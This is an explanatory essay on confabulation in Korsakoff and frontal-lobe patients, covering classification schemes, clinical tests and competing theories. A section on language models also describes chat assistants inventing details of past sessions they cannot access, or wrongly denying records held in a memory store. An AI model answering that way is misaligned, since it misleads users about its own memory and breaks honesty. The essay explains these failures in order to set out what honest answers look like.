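# How language models confabulate about memories they cannot access

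## What is confabulation, and what can a language model remember?

Confabulation is a false statement about one's past or present situation, made without intent to deceive. Neurologists see it mostly in patients with memory loss, who may give a fluent, sincere but false account of their week. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can produce similar statements. When a user asks about an earlier conversation that the model cannot access, the model sometimes describes one anyway and sometimes replies that it has no record of it.

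### What counts as confabulation

In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a patient whose memory was impaired by frontal lobe damage. Henry correctly said that he was married and had four children, but he said he had been married for four months when it had been 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he said they were adopted, which was also untrue. Henry believed what he said. On Bortolotti's account, someone who reports what they know to be untrue is lying, not confabulating.

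A person who guesses deliberately also differs from Henry, because guessers know that they are guessing. Confabulating patients have "a great feeling of rightness" and resist correction, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a clinical trial. The psychologists Coltheart and Turner, whom Bortolotti quotes, do not require that feeling in their definition. They count an answer as confabulation if the person lacks the information, does not admit it, and does not intend to deceive. Their definition is easier to apply to a language model, because an outsider can check whether the model had access to the information and whether it answered anyway. The condition about intent is still hard to apply, because nobody can determine intent from a transcript.

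Delusion is harder to distinguish from confabulation. *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* describes delusions as poorly grounded beliefs that people report with conviction and often act on, and some confabulating patients also report and act on such beliefs. The two differ mostly in subject and origin. A delusion may concern persecution, guilt or a mission from God, and it can occur without memory loss, while confabulations that arise from memory concern the patient's own past or plans. The distinction is not always clear, since the clinical trial also lists Capgras syndrome, in which patients misidentify people, as a confabulation that does not involve memory.

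Everyone misremembers things. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard laboratory demonstration, in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and many later recall the word "sleep", which was not on it. They are remembering a real list but get a detail wrong. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (Michaelian) compares misremembering to an illusion, which distorts something that is there, and confabulating to a hallucination, which corresponds to nothing there. The comparison is helpful but fits patients imperfectly, because much of what they report did happen at some other time. Henry, for example, had once been married for four months.

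Philosophers also dispute whether a confabulation has to be false. Michaelian and Bortolotti both think it doesn't, because a person with no access to the evidence may say something true by accident, and that doesn't make the process that produced the statement any better. Bernecker (2017) instead proposes a causal test in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*. Under this test, a genuine memory would have been different if the past had been different, and a confabulation lacks that dependence on the past.

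Bernecker's test probably gets closer to what goes wrong, but falsity is easier to check. Even checking falsity takes independent knowledge of what happened. Dalla Barba and La Corte, in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that most confabulations are plausible enough to fool a stranger. Their patient MG, waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had brought a friend to the neurology department that day, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Falsity is therefore a workable definition, with Bernecker's test used for confabulations that happen to be true.

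### Korsakoff syndrome and frontal damage

Korsakoff syndrome is a lasting loss of memory caused by a shortage of thiamine (vitamin B1). Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, defines it as a state in which memory and learning are impaired far more than other abilities, in a person who is otherwise alert and responsive. Wijnia's *A Clinician’s View of Wernicke-Korsakoff Syndrome* explains that it develops when doctors miss or undertreat Wernicke encephalopathy, an acute illness marked by confusion, an unsteady gait and abnormal eye movements. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome* estimates that alcohol abuse accounts for around 90% of thiamine deficiencies in industrialised countries. Other causes include weight-loss surgery, severe vomiting in pregnancy and hunger strikes. The damage is mainly to the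 thalamus and the mammillary bodies, deep in the brain. Patients struggle to form new memories, and *Alcohol-Related Thiamine Deficiency* notes that a few minutes after a long interview they may not remember that it took place. They also lose older memories, often reaching back 25 years or more. Their intelligence can remain intact. One of Kopelman's patients, a 47-year-old secretary, had a memory index below 50 but an IQ of 115, the same as her estimated IQ before the illness.

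The other group has damage to the frontal lobes or the regions just behind them, often from a burst aneurysm (a bulge in a weakened artery wall) on the anterior communicating artery. This short vessel links the two arteries that feed the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes, and its branches supply the basal forebrain, which connects to the brain's memory structures. Doctors have reported amnesia after surgery on such aneurysms since the 1950s. According to *Relationship between decreased cerebral blood flow and amnesia after microsurgery*, recent scans suggest that the blockage of one small branch is responsible, though the exact cause is still unsettled. The bleeding can also destroy part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eye sockets. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, argues that what matters is the location of the damage rather than its cause, since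 head injury and encephalitis can have the same effect. His claim covers patients who act on their false ideas, such as a retired psychiatrist hospitalized after a ruptured aneurysm who kept leaving therapy sessions to see patients of her own. The location varies more among people who confabulate in general. Caetano and colleagues cite a review in which 81% of them had damage to the prefrontal cortex. The two groups overlap, because many Korsakoff patients have shrunken frontal lobes.

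### What a model has to draw on

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the function again until the answer is complete. Apart from the randomness in picking tokens, the answer depends on the function's parameters, which are set during training, and the text it is given.

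A language model can draw on information in two places, its weights and its context window. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. They hold what the model has absorbed from its training text, including a good sense of what a conversation about a thesis tends to sound like. The context window is the text the model can read while it writes its answer. It holds the current session (one conversation, from first message to last) and usually a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Release notes* list a context window of one million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026, which is enough for several long novels. Long chats can still lose detail, because since November 2025 the Claude app has summarised earlier messages when a chat nears its limit.

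When a session ends, its text may stay on the company's servers and in the user's list of chats, but none of it passes into the weights. Suppose that two students open new sessions with the same assistant and type the same question: "What did we decide about my thesis last Tuesday?" One of them spent Tuesday evening settling her topic with the assistant. The other has never used it before. If the product adds nothing to either window, the model receives identical input in both cases, so

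P(answer | weights, context)

is the same for both students, for every possible answer. Whatever the model tells the first student about Tuesday cannot depend on what happened on Tuesday. By Bernecker's test, any detailed answer is a confabulation or a lucky hit.

Companies may, however, train later models on users' chats. OpenAI may do so with personal accounts when a setting allows it, according to its *Memory in ChatGPT*. Bonggolto (2026), in *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google’s training pipeline*, reports that Google now lets Gemini users save their chats without contributing them to training. Chats used for training influence a later model's weights along with an enormous amount of other text, so nobody can dependably use that model to look up one student's conversation from Tuesday.

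A product can carry information from one session to the next with a memory store, which is saved text about earlier sessions that the product can place in the context window. The store changes what the model reads but not the model itself. *Claude Memory*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), describes two ways of doing this. ChatGPT at that time began every new conversation with details from earlier ones, taken only from the user's side. Claude began without any such details but could search past chats. The store is separate from the context window, as Google's help page for Gemini shows. If a user turns off personalisation in the middle of a chat, Gemini can no longer use past chats but can still use the earlier parts of the current one.

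In late 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep some memory across sessions. Many details used to be lost as soon as a chat ended, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s memory explained*. OpenAI's *Dreaming* dates ChatGPT's first memory feature, a list of notes that users had mostly asked it to keep, to April 2024. A year later OpenAI added a background process that compiles memories from past chats, and in June 2026 it began releasing a stronger version, starting with paying US users. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, wrote that free users had the most to gain. Claude's memory reached free users in March 2026 and is on by default for individual accounts, but searching past chats still requires a paid plan (Anthropic, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*). Google began extending Gemini's memory of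 past chats to free users outside Europe in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). The setting is on by default in Canada, according to Google's announcement there, *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. In November Google added a summary of what Gemini remembers, which users can edit. It was officially for paying adults in the US, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it working on a free account elsewhere.

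### One question in four situations

So the student's question about last Tuesday can reach a model under quite different conditions, and the honest answer changes with them.

| Situation | What the model can read about Tuesday | An honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| No memory store | Nothing | "I can't see earlier sessions. If you paste in what you have, I can work from that." |
| A store that holds the session | The decision, once its text is in the context window | "You decided to drop the survey and keep the two case studies." |
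| A store that lacks the session | Nothing, though there may be notes from other days | "I have notes about your thesis, but no record of a decision last Tuesday." |
| A session that never happened | Nothing, whatever else the store holds | "I find no record of that conversation, and I can't tell whether it took place." |

If there is no store of past sessions, "I don't remember" is true but slightly misleading, because it suggests a lapse when the model never had access. If the store holds the session and the product has placed the text in the context window, the same sentence is false. This false denial is as much a misreport as an invented decision would be, though the student may mistake it for modesty.

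A model with a search tool needs to search before it can honestly answer a question about what it remembers. If the record is in the store but the model has not yet looked for it, "I don't remember" is accurate about the context window but useless to the student, and "There is no record" is a claim the model has not checked.

A store can lack a session for ordinary reasons. According to Anthropic, the student may have used an incognito chat, paused the memory feature, or held the conversation inside a project, which has a separate memory. Claude's memory also leaves out topics such as health or religion unless the user opts in. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories either, and OpenAI warns that memory "does not retain every detail from every conversation". The store may therefore contain the title of the student's thesis, her supervisor's name and her deadline, but nothing about Tuesday.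 The answer "I don't remember" would then be accurate about Tuesday's decision but not about the thesis. An invented answer would probably be hardest to spot in this situation, because the model could surround it with true details.

If the session never happened, the student's question contains the false presupposition that it did. "I don't remember" is then true, but it doesn't correct the presupposition, and the student may conclude that the assistant has forgotten a real conversation. The model usually has no grounds for saying that no such conversation occurred, because a session missing from the store and a session that never happened can put exactly the same text in the context window. When they do, the model can't tell which is the case, and "We never discussed your thesis" would be true only by luck. To justify a firmer denial, the model needs a store that is known to be complete,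 so the design of the store affects how much the model can honestly say.

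## What do Korsakoff and frontal patients say about a past they cannot recall?

Some patients with severe amnesia say they can't remember. Others describe something that never happened, or that happened decades ago, and a few act on it. Neurologists have classified these false accounts for more than a century by what prompts them, how believable they are and what the patient does next, but they have often confused these criteria.

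### How neurologists classify confabulations

In 1901 the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished two forms of confabulation, partly by motive. In confabulation of embarrassment, which later writers called momentary confabulation, a question exposes a gap in the patient's memory, and the patient covers it with an answer. The spontaneous form, according to Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation Bridge Between Neurology and Psychiatry*, went beyond what was needed to cover a gap and was often fantastic, meaning grossly implausible.

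In 1972 Berlyne revised the distinction to focus more on content. He kept the two types, momentary and fantastic, but Caetano and colleagues explain that he saw momentary confabulations as based on real memories of the patient's life and held that a question could prompt them. In 1987 Kopelman renamed the types provoked and spontaneous, which shifted the emphasis to what triggers a confabulation. He regarded the provoked kind as a normal response to a weak memory, since healthy people sometimes produce it too.

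People still mixed up the criteria after adopting the new names. Schnider (2003), in *Spontaneous confabulation and the adaptation of thought to ongoing reality*, complained that many authors described spontaneous confabulations as fantastic and grandiose, and assumed they were a more severe form of the same disorder. But a patient can volunteer an ordinary falsehood or give a bizarre answer to a simple question.

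It is also hard to establish that a confabulation is spontaneous. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) point out in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* that an examiner can never be sure of not having prompted it, and that even being watched might trigger it. They therefore adopted Berlyne's criterion of whether the patient ever acts on the confabulation. If a man says he is going to address parliament, his confabulation counts as spontaneous only if he acts on it, for example by packing his suitcase.

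Schnider later expanded the scheme to four forms. In *Forms of confabulation* (2012), Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues described them and tested patients for each.

| Form | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | A false item in a memory test | Recalling a word that came from a different test |
| Momentary | A false account in reply to a question or remark | "I have been here two days", after ten weeks in hospital |
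| Fantastic | A nonsensical or impossible story | Soldiers landed in the garden by helicopter to kill the patient, a spy |
| Behaviourally spontaneous | False accounts that the patient acts on, with disorientation | Packing a suitcase to go home and feed a small son who is now an adult |

The forms of confabulation overlap. Patients with behaviourally spontaneous confabulation also produce momentary confabulations in conversation, and some patients produce momentary confabulations without much prompting. The term "provoked" usually covers both intrusions and false answers to questions, but Schnider and his colleagues used it in 1996 for intrusions alone.

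### Three patients

Kopelman describes C, a 61-year-old man who was drinking a bottle of whisky a day when a neighbour found him collapsed on the pavement in the early 2000s. Doctors diagnosed Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome, and a scan showed his frontal lobes had shrunk. C said the year was 1976 and that he was 42. He named Richard Nixon as US president and Margaret Thatcher as British prime minister, although the two were never in office at the same time. On another occasion he said the president was "that jolly joker, Carter".

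When C had been in hospital for about ten weeks, he was asked how long he had been there. He said two days, but that he had been there quite a few times on previous "projects" when he visited his brother. He said he had no project at the moment but had worked with chickens, sorting and weighing them. He placed the hospital, which was in central London, near the coast of Essex. He said he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother came every week. He was much more fluent when asked about his time in the Air Force, 35 years earlier, and described the chief technician's arm badge. Kopelman calls C's confabulation spontaneous but doesn't report him acting on it, so it is unclear where he would fall under Schnider's criterion.

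Schnider and colleagues describe a 58-year-old woman, Patient 1, who had damage to the basal forebrain after an aneurysm burst on her anterior communicating artery. She did not believe she was in a hospital. She said she had several rooms in the building, explained how she had arranged them, and walked into another patient's room, calling it her living room. She left a test session to watch her children, who she said were playing on the terrace. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she had to go and feed her little boy. Her children were all adults, and she got upset whenever anyone told her so. After four months she had not improved, and she moved to a closed unit.

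Patient 9 in the same study confabulated only when questioned. She was 53, with a history of heavy drinking and damage to the right frontal and parietal lobes after an aneurysm burst on a different artery. She would make up a reason why the hospital had to be in another city. When asked about her plans for the day, she would invent unrealistic activities, but she never acted on them, and her behaviour never showed whether she believed what she said.

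She was also paralysed on her left side, which makes her inaction harder to interpret. But in the clinical trial by Triviño and colleagues, *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, patients with paralysis on one side still tried to get up and go to work or do the housework, and staff had to restrain them to keep them from falling.

### How much of it once happened

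A lot of what these patients say was true at another time. C said he had been working as an aircraft technician the previous year, but he had done that job 30 years earlier. He also said he had recently married a local girl in Lancaster, but he had married long ago and the couple had since separated. Patient 1 did once have small children to look after.

In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte use the term habits confabulation for mistaking a habit for a single event. They describe it as by far the most frequent type of confabulation, whether or not a question prompts it. A hospital patient asked what he did yesterday may say that he went to work, or had dinner at home as usual. Their patient CA, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome, described her illness to a doctor in a way that would have been plausible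 for a child. She said that it had begun with a sore throat, that she couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor.

Old routines also seem to shape what patients try to do. In Nahum and colleagues' study, ten patients acted on their confabulations. Five of them repeatedly tried to leave the unit to go to work, and another prepared for dinner guests who were not coming.

Some confabulations do not fit this pattern. One of the ten believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly. Patient 2 in the 1996 study, a 45-year-old motorcyclist, told some true stories, which his relatives confirmed. Others were entirely invented, though mostly about his normal pastimes. He once went into a physician's office and asked to use the telephone to arrange that afternoon's deer hunt with his friends. The story reflected one of his hobbies,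 but may not have been based on any particular hunt. Estimates of how often confabulations are displaced memories depend on relatives, because a clinician can recognise such a memory only if somebody knows when the event really took place.

Estimates of fantastic content vary with what researchers count. Dalla Barba and La Corte report that bizarre or implausible statements made up less than 5% of all confabulations. In the clinical trial, 12 of 20 patients had fantastic confabulations, such as believing that the hospital was an art exhibition, though six of the 12 had them only sporadically. These figures can both be right because the first counts statements and the second counts patients. Someone who made one impossible statement and thirty plausible ones would be counted among the 12 but add very little to the percentage of bizarre statements.

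### How clinicians measure confabulation

The main instrument is the Confabulation Battery, which the neurologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba designed for patients who confabulate. It has 165 questions, 15 in each of 11 domains. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) lists the domains. Three concern the patient's own past, present and future: memory for particular events, orientation in time and place, and personal plans. Six concern knowledge: facts about the patient's own life, the meanings of words, three kinds of general knowledge (recent, contemporary and historical), and forecasts about the wider world. In the remaining two, the right answer is "I don't know".

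A shorter Spanish version has 60 questions. "What did you eat for dinner last night?" tests memory for an event. Questions about the patient's age and address test personal facts, and "What happened to the Twin Towers?" tests general knowledge. Patients also answer questions about the future of the wider world, such as what important medical breakthrough is likely in the next ten years.

Belli and colleagues sort each answer as correct, wrong, a confabulation or "I don't know". Telling a wrong answer from a confabulation takes some judgement. For questions about the patient's own life, the scorer first has to find out what is true, usually from relatives or hospital staff. The distinction then depends largely on how far off the answer is. Anyone might give yesterday's date by mistake, but C's answer of 1976 is clearly a confabulation.

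General knowledge is harder to score, because healthy people also believe false things. C thought that the Pope and Marilyn Monroe had been assassinated, which Kopelman gives as an example of C's confabulation but also calls an understandable error. C gave 11 confabulations about events, nine about time and place and seven about personal facts, while the two healthy people tested for comparison gave none. On general knowledge, the healthy pair averaged five and C gave only two. Nahum and colleagues cite other research in which healthy people produced no confabulations in any part of the questionnaire. The scorers probably used different criteria for what counted as a confabulation. The personal questions are therefore a better guide than the total score to whether someone confabulates.

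Even a patient's score on personal facts can be misleading. Kopelman's patient E, who had large areas of dead tissue in both frontal lobes, scored seven, the same as C. But Kopelman classes E as non-confabulating, and E gave no confabulations about events, time or place.

The battery consists of questions, so it can directly detect only provoked confabulation. To learn what patients say and do unprompted, researchers can ask carers to rate them on the Nijmegen–Venray Confabulation List, a 20-item scale. Heirene, John and Roderique-Davies (2018), in *Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools*, report that the list separated Korsakoff patients from other people with alcohol problems better than the battery did. Carers mostly agreed in their ratings, perhaps partly because they knew each patient's diagnosis.

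Intrusions are the easiest form to count. The examiner reads out a list of words, asks the patient to recall it several times, and counts the recalled words that were not on it. In one such test, 100 healthy people produced an average of one false word each across all their recall attempts, while one patient in the 1996 study produced 65.

### How common it is and how long it lasts

Some forms of confabulation appear to be more common than others. All 19 amnesic patients who took the questionnaire in Nahum and colleagues' study gave at least one confabulation. Ten of the study's 29 patients acted on their confabulations. All 29 were in hospital for rehabilitation and had severe memory loss, so these figures are weak evidence of how common confabulation is among people with frontal damage in general.

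Borsutzky, Fujiwara and colleagues (2008) interviewed 42 people with long-standing Korsakoff syndrome for *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients*, the largest of these studies of the syndrome. The patients confabulated more than healthy people did, mostly about events in their own lives. Kopelman found that momentary confabulation persisted in half of his Korsakoff cases.

Spontaneous confabulation usually fades. Kopelman says it typically lasts nine months to three years, and sometimes much less. One of his patients, a secretary, confabulated profusely but stopped within about a month of her admission. Two others confabulated spontaneously when they first fell ill but no longer did seven or eight years later, though their memory was still poor. C's confabulation lasted at least 12 weeks, which Kopelman attributes to C's shrunken frontal lobes. He adds that some recent studies have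 found that spontaneous confabulation persists in at least some patients.

There is no comparable estimate for frontal damage. In Nahum and colleagues' study, four of the nine patients with a burst aneurysm on the anterior communicating artery acted on their confabulations. Triviño and colleagues found 24 patients with spontaneous confabulation during two years in which their hospital service treated about 500 people with brain injuries. That is roughly 5%, but the figure covers injuries anywhere in the brain and leaves out patients who recovered within three months, as well as anyone with a history of alcohol or drug abuse. Some of the 24 had confabulated for a very long time, including one man who was still confabulating five years after a head injury.

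It is hard to tell from this evidence how Korsakoff and frontal patients differ. Two of the three people with Korsakoff syndrome in Nahum and colleagues' sample acted on their confabulations, but three people are far too few to compare with four out of nine. C and Patient 1 had different illnesses, but both described a life they had led decades earlier. C's frontal lobes had also shrunk, so his case does not show what Korsakoff syndrome is like without frontal damage.

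Confabulation is rarer in Alzheimer's disease, according to Belli and colleagues, especially compared with frontotemporal dementia, which mainly affects the frontal and temporal lobes. Provoked confabulation is more frequent in the mild stages of Alzheimer's disease and spontaneous confabulation in the advanced stages, whereas in Korsakoff syndrome spontaneous confabulation tends to appear early and fade. The content can be much the same. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the example of a patient who claims to have spent the weekend at a friend's house when she was in hospital. Belli and colleagues describe an unusual case, A.R., a 77-year-old woman who began to confabulate early in her illness. Pictures of foreign cities prompted her to describe journeys she had never made, and when doctors questioned her, she gave plausible reasons for having no photographs.

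### Can one form occur without the other?

Schnider and colleagues gave a word-list test to 16 amnesic patients, six of whom had acted on a confabulation. The six did not produce more false words than the other ten (P = 0.9). Their scores ranged from 0 to 65, and those of the other ten from 1 to 37. This suggests that spontaneous confabulation is not simply a more severe form of provoked confabulation. If it were, the patients who acted on their false beliefs should also have done worse on the test.

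The groups were so small that a test could easily miss a moderate link, and the individual cases are more persuasive. Patient 1, who packed her suitcase to go and feed her son, produced no false words. She was usually astonished to hear that there had been a list. Patient 16, a 42-year-old woman who had been hit by a car, produced 37 false words, most of which came from other tests, some taken days before. Yet she knew where she was and what day it was, soon managed her daily activities by herself, and never confabulated in conversation.

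But a word list is a narrow test that has little to do with the patient's life. Nahum and colleagues used both a word list and Dalla Barba's questions. The word list gave the same result as in 1996, but the questions did not. Patients who acted on their confabulations gave an average of ten false answers, against five for the others (P = 0.04). Some of the questions test orientation, and disorientation is part of the definition of behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, so a difference on those is expected. Without them, the averages were 4.3 and 1.7, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But it was proportionally as large, and only 19 people took the questionnaire, so the result does not rule out a link between acting on confabulations and giving more false answers.

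In individual patients, acting on confabulations and giving false answers to questions again did not always go together. One man with Korsakoff syndrome acted on his confabulations but gave only one false answer, while another gave seven and never acted on them. In the clinical trial, two of the 24 patients with spontaneous confabulation did not confabulate when interviewed. The most extreme case is A.G., a man with Alzheimer's disease who answered all 165 questions of the Confabulation Battery correctly while his spontaneous confabulations continued. He is a less convincing example than he sounds, because his claims that his wife was drugging him so she could meet a lover and that his sister was stealing from him could have been delusions. Belli and colleagues decided that they probably weren't, but other clinicians might disagree.

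The evidence for independence is therefore good for intrusions but weaker for false answers to questions. In Korsakoff syndrome, spontaneous confabulation fades while momentary confabulation often persists, but this could also happen if the two were severe and mild forms of a single disorder. A single disorder explains patients like Patient 1 less easily, because she had the supposedly severe form without any intrusions.

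## Why do these patients confabulate, and what helps them?

One explanation may not cover every kind of confabulation, because some patients act on their confabulations without producing false words in a memory test, and others do the reverse. Poor memory can't be the whole explanation, because many people with severe amnesia never confabulate. Schnider and colleagues also found that some patients who acted on their confabulations were as good as healthy people at recognising an item they had seen about 20 items earlier. Researchers have proposed five main accounts of what else goes wrong.

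### Filling gaps to avoid embarrassment

The oldest idea, already implicit in Bonhoeffer's phrase "confabulation of embarrassment", is that patients make things up to hide gaps in their memory. In 1994 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual still described confabulation as a way of filling gaps. The idea fits patients like Schnider's Patient 9, who made things up only when someone questioned her and played down any mention of her bad memory. Much of the support for it comes from clinical impressions like these.

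One way to test the idea is to ask questions that nobody could answer. Dalla Barba's questionnaire includes some, and Triviño and colleagues give examples from the Spanish version, which asks patients what they did on March 13, 1985, who won the World Cup in 1977 (there was no tournament that year) and what the meaningless word "adikapo" means. Healthy people say "I don't know", and so do many patients who confabulate about yesterday. But Kopelman's patient C, the former aircraft technician, had a raised confabulation score on the unanswerable questions about his own past, as did an earlier patient, AB.

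Schnider and colleagues mixed 15 ordinary questions, such as "Where is Los Angeles?", with 15 about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?", so that there was nothing to remember about them. Of the 15 patients who took the test, nine answered none of the fake questions, and two of those nine had acted on their confabulations. On average, 12 healthy people answered 0.8 fake questions, the amnesic patients who had never acted on a confabulation answered 1.1, and those who had acted on one answered 3.2. The differences were not statistically significant (P = 0.50). Patients who produced more false words in the word-list test were not significantly more likely to answer fake questions.

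In 1977 Mercer and colleagues had tried something similar, but put more pressure on patients to answer. In a later session, they repeated questions to which a patient had replied "I don't know", pretending that the patient had given an answer and the examiner had forgotten to write it down. Patients who confabulated more were no more likely to produce an answer than those who confabulated less.

Patients who confabulate can fill some gaps in their memory and leave others open, so a desire to fill gaps doesn't alone explain why they confabulate. A man who has forgotten both last night's dinner and what he did on 13 March 1985 may confabulate only about the dinner. This is probably because he has eaten thousands of dinners, so the question about last night brings to mind something that feels like an answer, while the question about the date brings nothing to mind. In the 2017 treatment trial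 by Triviño and colleagues, all 20 patients acted on their confabulations, but in memory tests before treatment they gave no answer to more than a third of the items.

With only five patients in that group, the test could easily have missed a real difference, especially since their average of 3.2 is four times the healthy average. Three patients answered more fake questions than any healthy person did, and two of those three had produced the most false words in the whole study, so a few patients may fill gaps freely. Supporters of the embarrassment account could also argue that nobody is ashamed of not knowing what they did in March 1985, whereas forgetting last night's dinner is alarming. The results count against a general urge to answer, but not against embarrassment about things a person ought to know. However, embarrassment poorly explains why a patient leaves a room to look after her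 children when nobody has asked her anything.

### Searching memory and checking the result

To remember last Saturday, a person has to work out what to look for and then judge whether what comes to mind belongs to that day. In 1996 the psychologists Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice argued that people confabulate when they lose this control over recollection. Morris Moscovitch, Asaf Gilboa and others in Toronto developed a related account, known as strategic retrieval. A retired man might briefly think that he went to work yesterday and then dismiss the thought, but a confabulating patient accepts it.

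In the Toronto version, as Triviño and colleagues summarise it, this can go wrong at two points. The first comes before the person is aware of the memory, when the brain assesses whether it is relevant and produces a feeling of rightness. The second comes later, when the person can deliberately search further and verify what they have found. A fault at the first point would explain why patients are so sure of themselves, and a fault at the second would explain why they don't notice contradictions.

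Some of the best evidence about searching comes from Schnider and colleagues, who had expected a different result. Among their 16 amnesic patients, those who produced more false words also recalled more true ones after a delay (a correlation of 0.76) and were better at listing words on request, a common test of frontal lobe function (0.51). The second correlation held when the team added 12 more patients. The researchers concluded that these patients search a damaged memory widely and so bring up more words, both true and false. They had also seen some patients who confabulated only in their first memory tests and others who started only after several months. This variation looks more like a strategy than a fixed defect.

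A treated case supports the idea that checking matters. *Exploring the clinical management of confabulation within neuropsychology services* (Brooks, 2022) describes a 42-year-old man with a ruptured aneurysm who swore constantly and had confabulatory outbursts. His therapists, Dayus and van den Broek, interviewed him on familiar topics and trained him to press a clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing. They praised him when his count came close to theirs. His confabulatory outbursts fell from 5.65 a day to 0.15, although the training targeted swearing, not memory. We would expect this if both problems came from poor self-monitoring. But he was a single patient, and the therapists also gave him a lot of attention, which may have helped.

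The monitoring account does not easily explain the results of frontal lobe tests. If patients confabulate because they have lost the ability to plan a search and check the outcome, they should do badly on tests of planning and self-control. But in the 1996 study, patients who acted on their confabulations did no worse on these tests than other amnesic patients (P > 0.5 for every measure). The correlation with listing words is also a problem, because patients with better preserved frontal function on that test confabulated more. The early, unconscious stage in the Toronto account avoids this problem, since ordinary tests of planning would not detect a fault there. But that stage is much closer to what Schnider proposes, which makes the two accounts harder to tell apart.

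### Failing to filter out what is not current

Schnider attributes confabulation to a failure to recognize which thoughts refer to the present. People rarely confuse memories, plans and daydreams with what is going on around them. He credits this to reality filtering, in which the orbitofrontal cortex signals that a thought does not refer to the present. Without that signal, an old duty feels like a current one, and the patient may act on it and justify it with a story when challenged. She may also store the thought as if it had been a real event, which would explain why some patients later "remember" things they had only talked about.

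To measure this ability, Schnider and colleagues devised a continuous recognition task with two runs.

1. The examiner shows 120 pictures one after another, for two seconds each. Eight of the pictures come back five times during the run, and the others appear only once.
2. At each picture, the patient says whether they have already seen exactly that picture in this run. A "yes" to a repeated picture is a hit, and a "yes" to a picture on its first appearance is a false positive. A perfect score is 40 hits and no false positives.
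3. An hour later the examiner shows the same pictures again, but eight different ones now come back. The examiner tells the patient to forget the first run and count only repetitions within the new one.

Patients can get through the first run on familiarity alone, because a picture that looks familiar must have appeared already. In the second run every picture looks familiar. The patient now has to sense whether the familiarity comes from the current run or from an hour ago. The index, which later became known as temporal context confusion, compares false positives across the two runs:

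index = (FP₂ / hits₂) − (FP₁ / hits₁)

FP is the number of false positives, and the subscripts refer to the runs. Dividing by hits adjusts for patients who recognise little or who tend to say "yes" when in doubt. The numbers below are invented to show how the index works.

| Invented person | Run 1: false positives / hits | Run 2: false positives / hits | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2 / 38 = 0.05 | 3 / 38 = 0.08 | 0.03 |
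| Amnesic, doesn't confabulate | 10 / 25 = 0.40 | 11 / 25 = 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Amnesic, acts on confabulations | 4 / 36 = 0.11 | 18 / 30 = 0.60 | 0.49 |

Judging by the first run, the amnesic person in the second row has a worse memory than the one in the third, but has almost the same index as the healthy person. So the index doesn't simply measure how bad someone's memory is.

The five patients who had acted on their confabulations all scored higher on the test than any of the ten other amnesic patients or any healthy person. The three patients with the most severe confabulation had the highest scores. The index did not predict how many false words a patient would produce in the word-list test, which is another reason to think that intrusions have a different cause.

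Five patients is a small sample, but Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice (2010), in *Spontaneous confabulation, temporal context confusion and reality monitoring*, replicated the result in three patients who had had aneurysms on the anterior communicating artery. This is especially persuasive because Shallice had helped to develop the monitoring account. Schnider, Valenza and colleagues (2002), in *Early Cortical Distinction between Memories that Pertain to Ongoing Reality*, reported that the worse patients did on the second run, the more disoriented they were about time, place and circumstances. Performance on the first run, which measures learning, was not as closely related to disorientation.

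Schnider's 2013 review adds evidence from recovering patients and healthy people. When patients regained the ability to do the second run, they also stopped acting on false ideas and knew where they were again. In healthy people, repeated runs activated the same part of the orbitofrontal cortex that is most often damaged in these patients. Electrical recordings from the scalp showed that the brain treats a picture from the earlier run differently after 200 to 300 milliseconds, whereas recognition takes 400 to 600. If that is right, the brain sorts the memory before the person recognizes the picture, which seems too early for the deliberate checking that Burgess and Shallice described.

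Schnider thinks the filter developed from a much older ability called extinction, which is learning that an expected reward no longer comes. The retired psychiatrist kept leaving therapy to see patients who were never there, and she did not learn from their absence. To test this idea, his group asked amnesic patients to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Patients who confused reality learned to predict the target as well as other amnesic patients did, but they had more trouble switching when it moved to the other face. The harder they found it to switch, the more disoriented they were.

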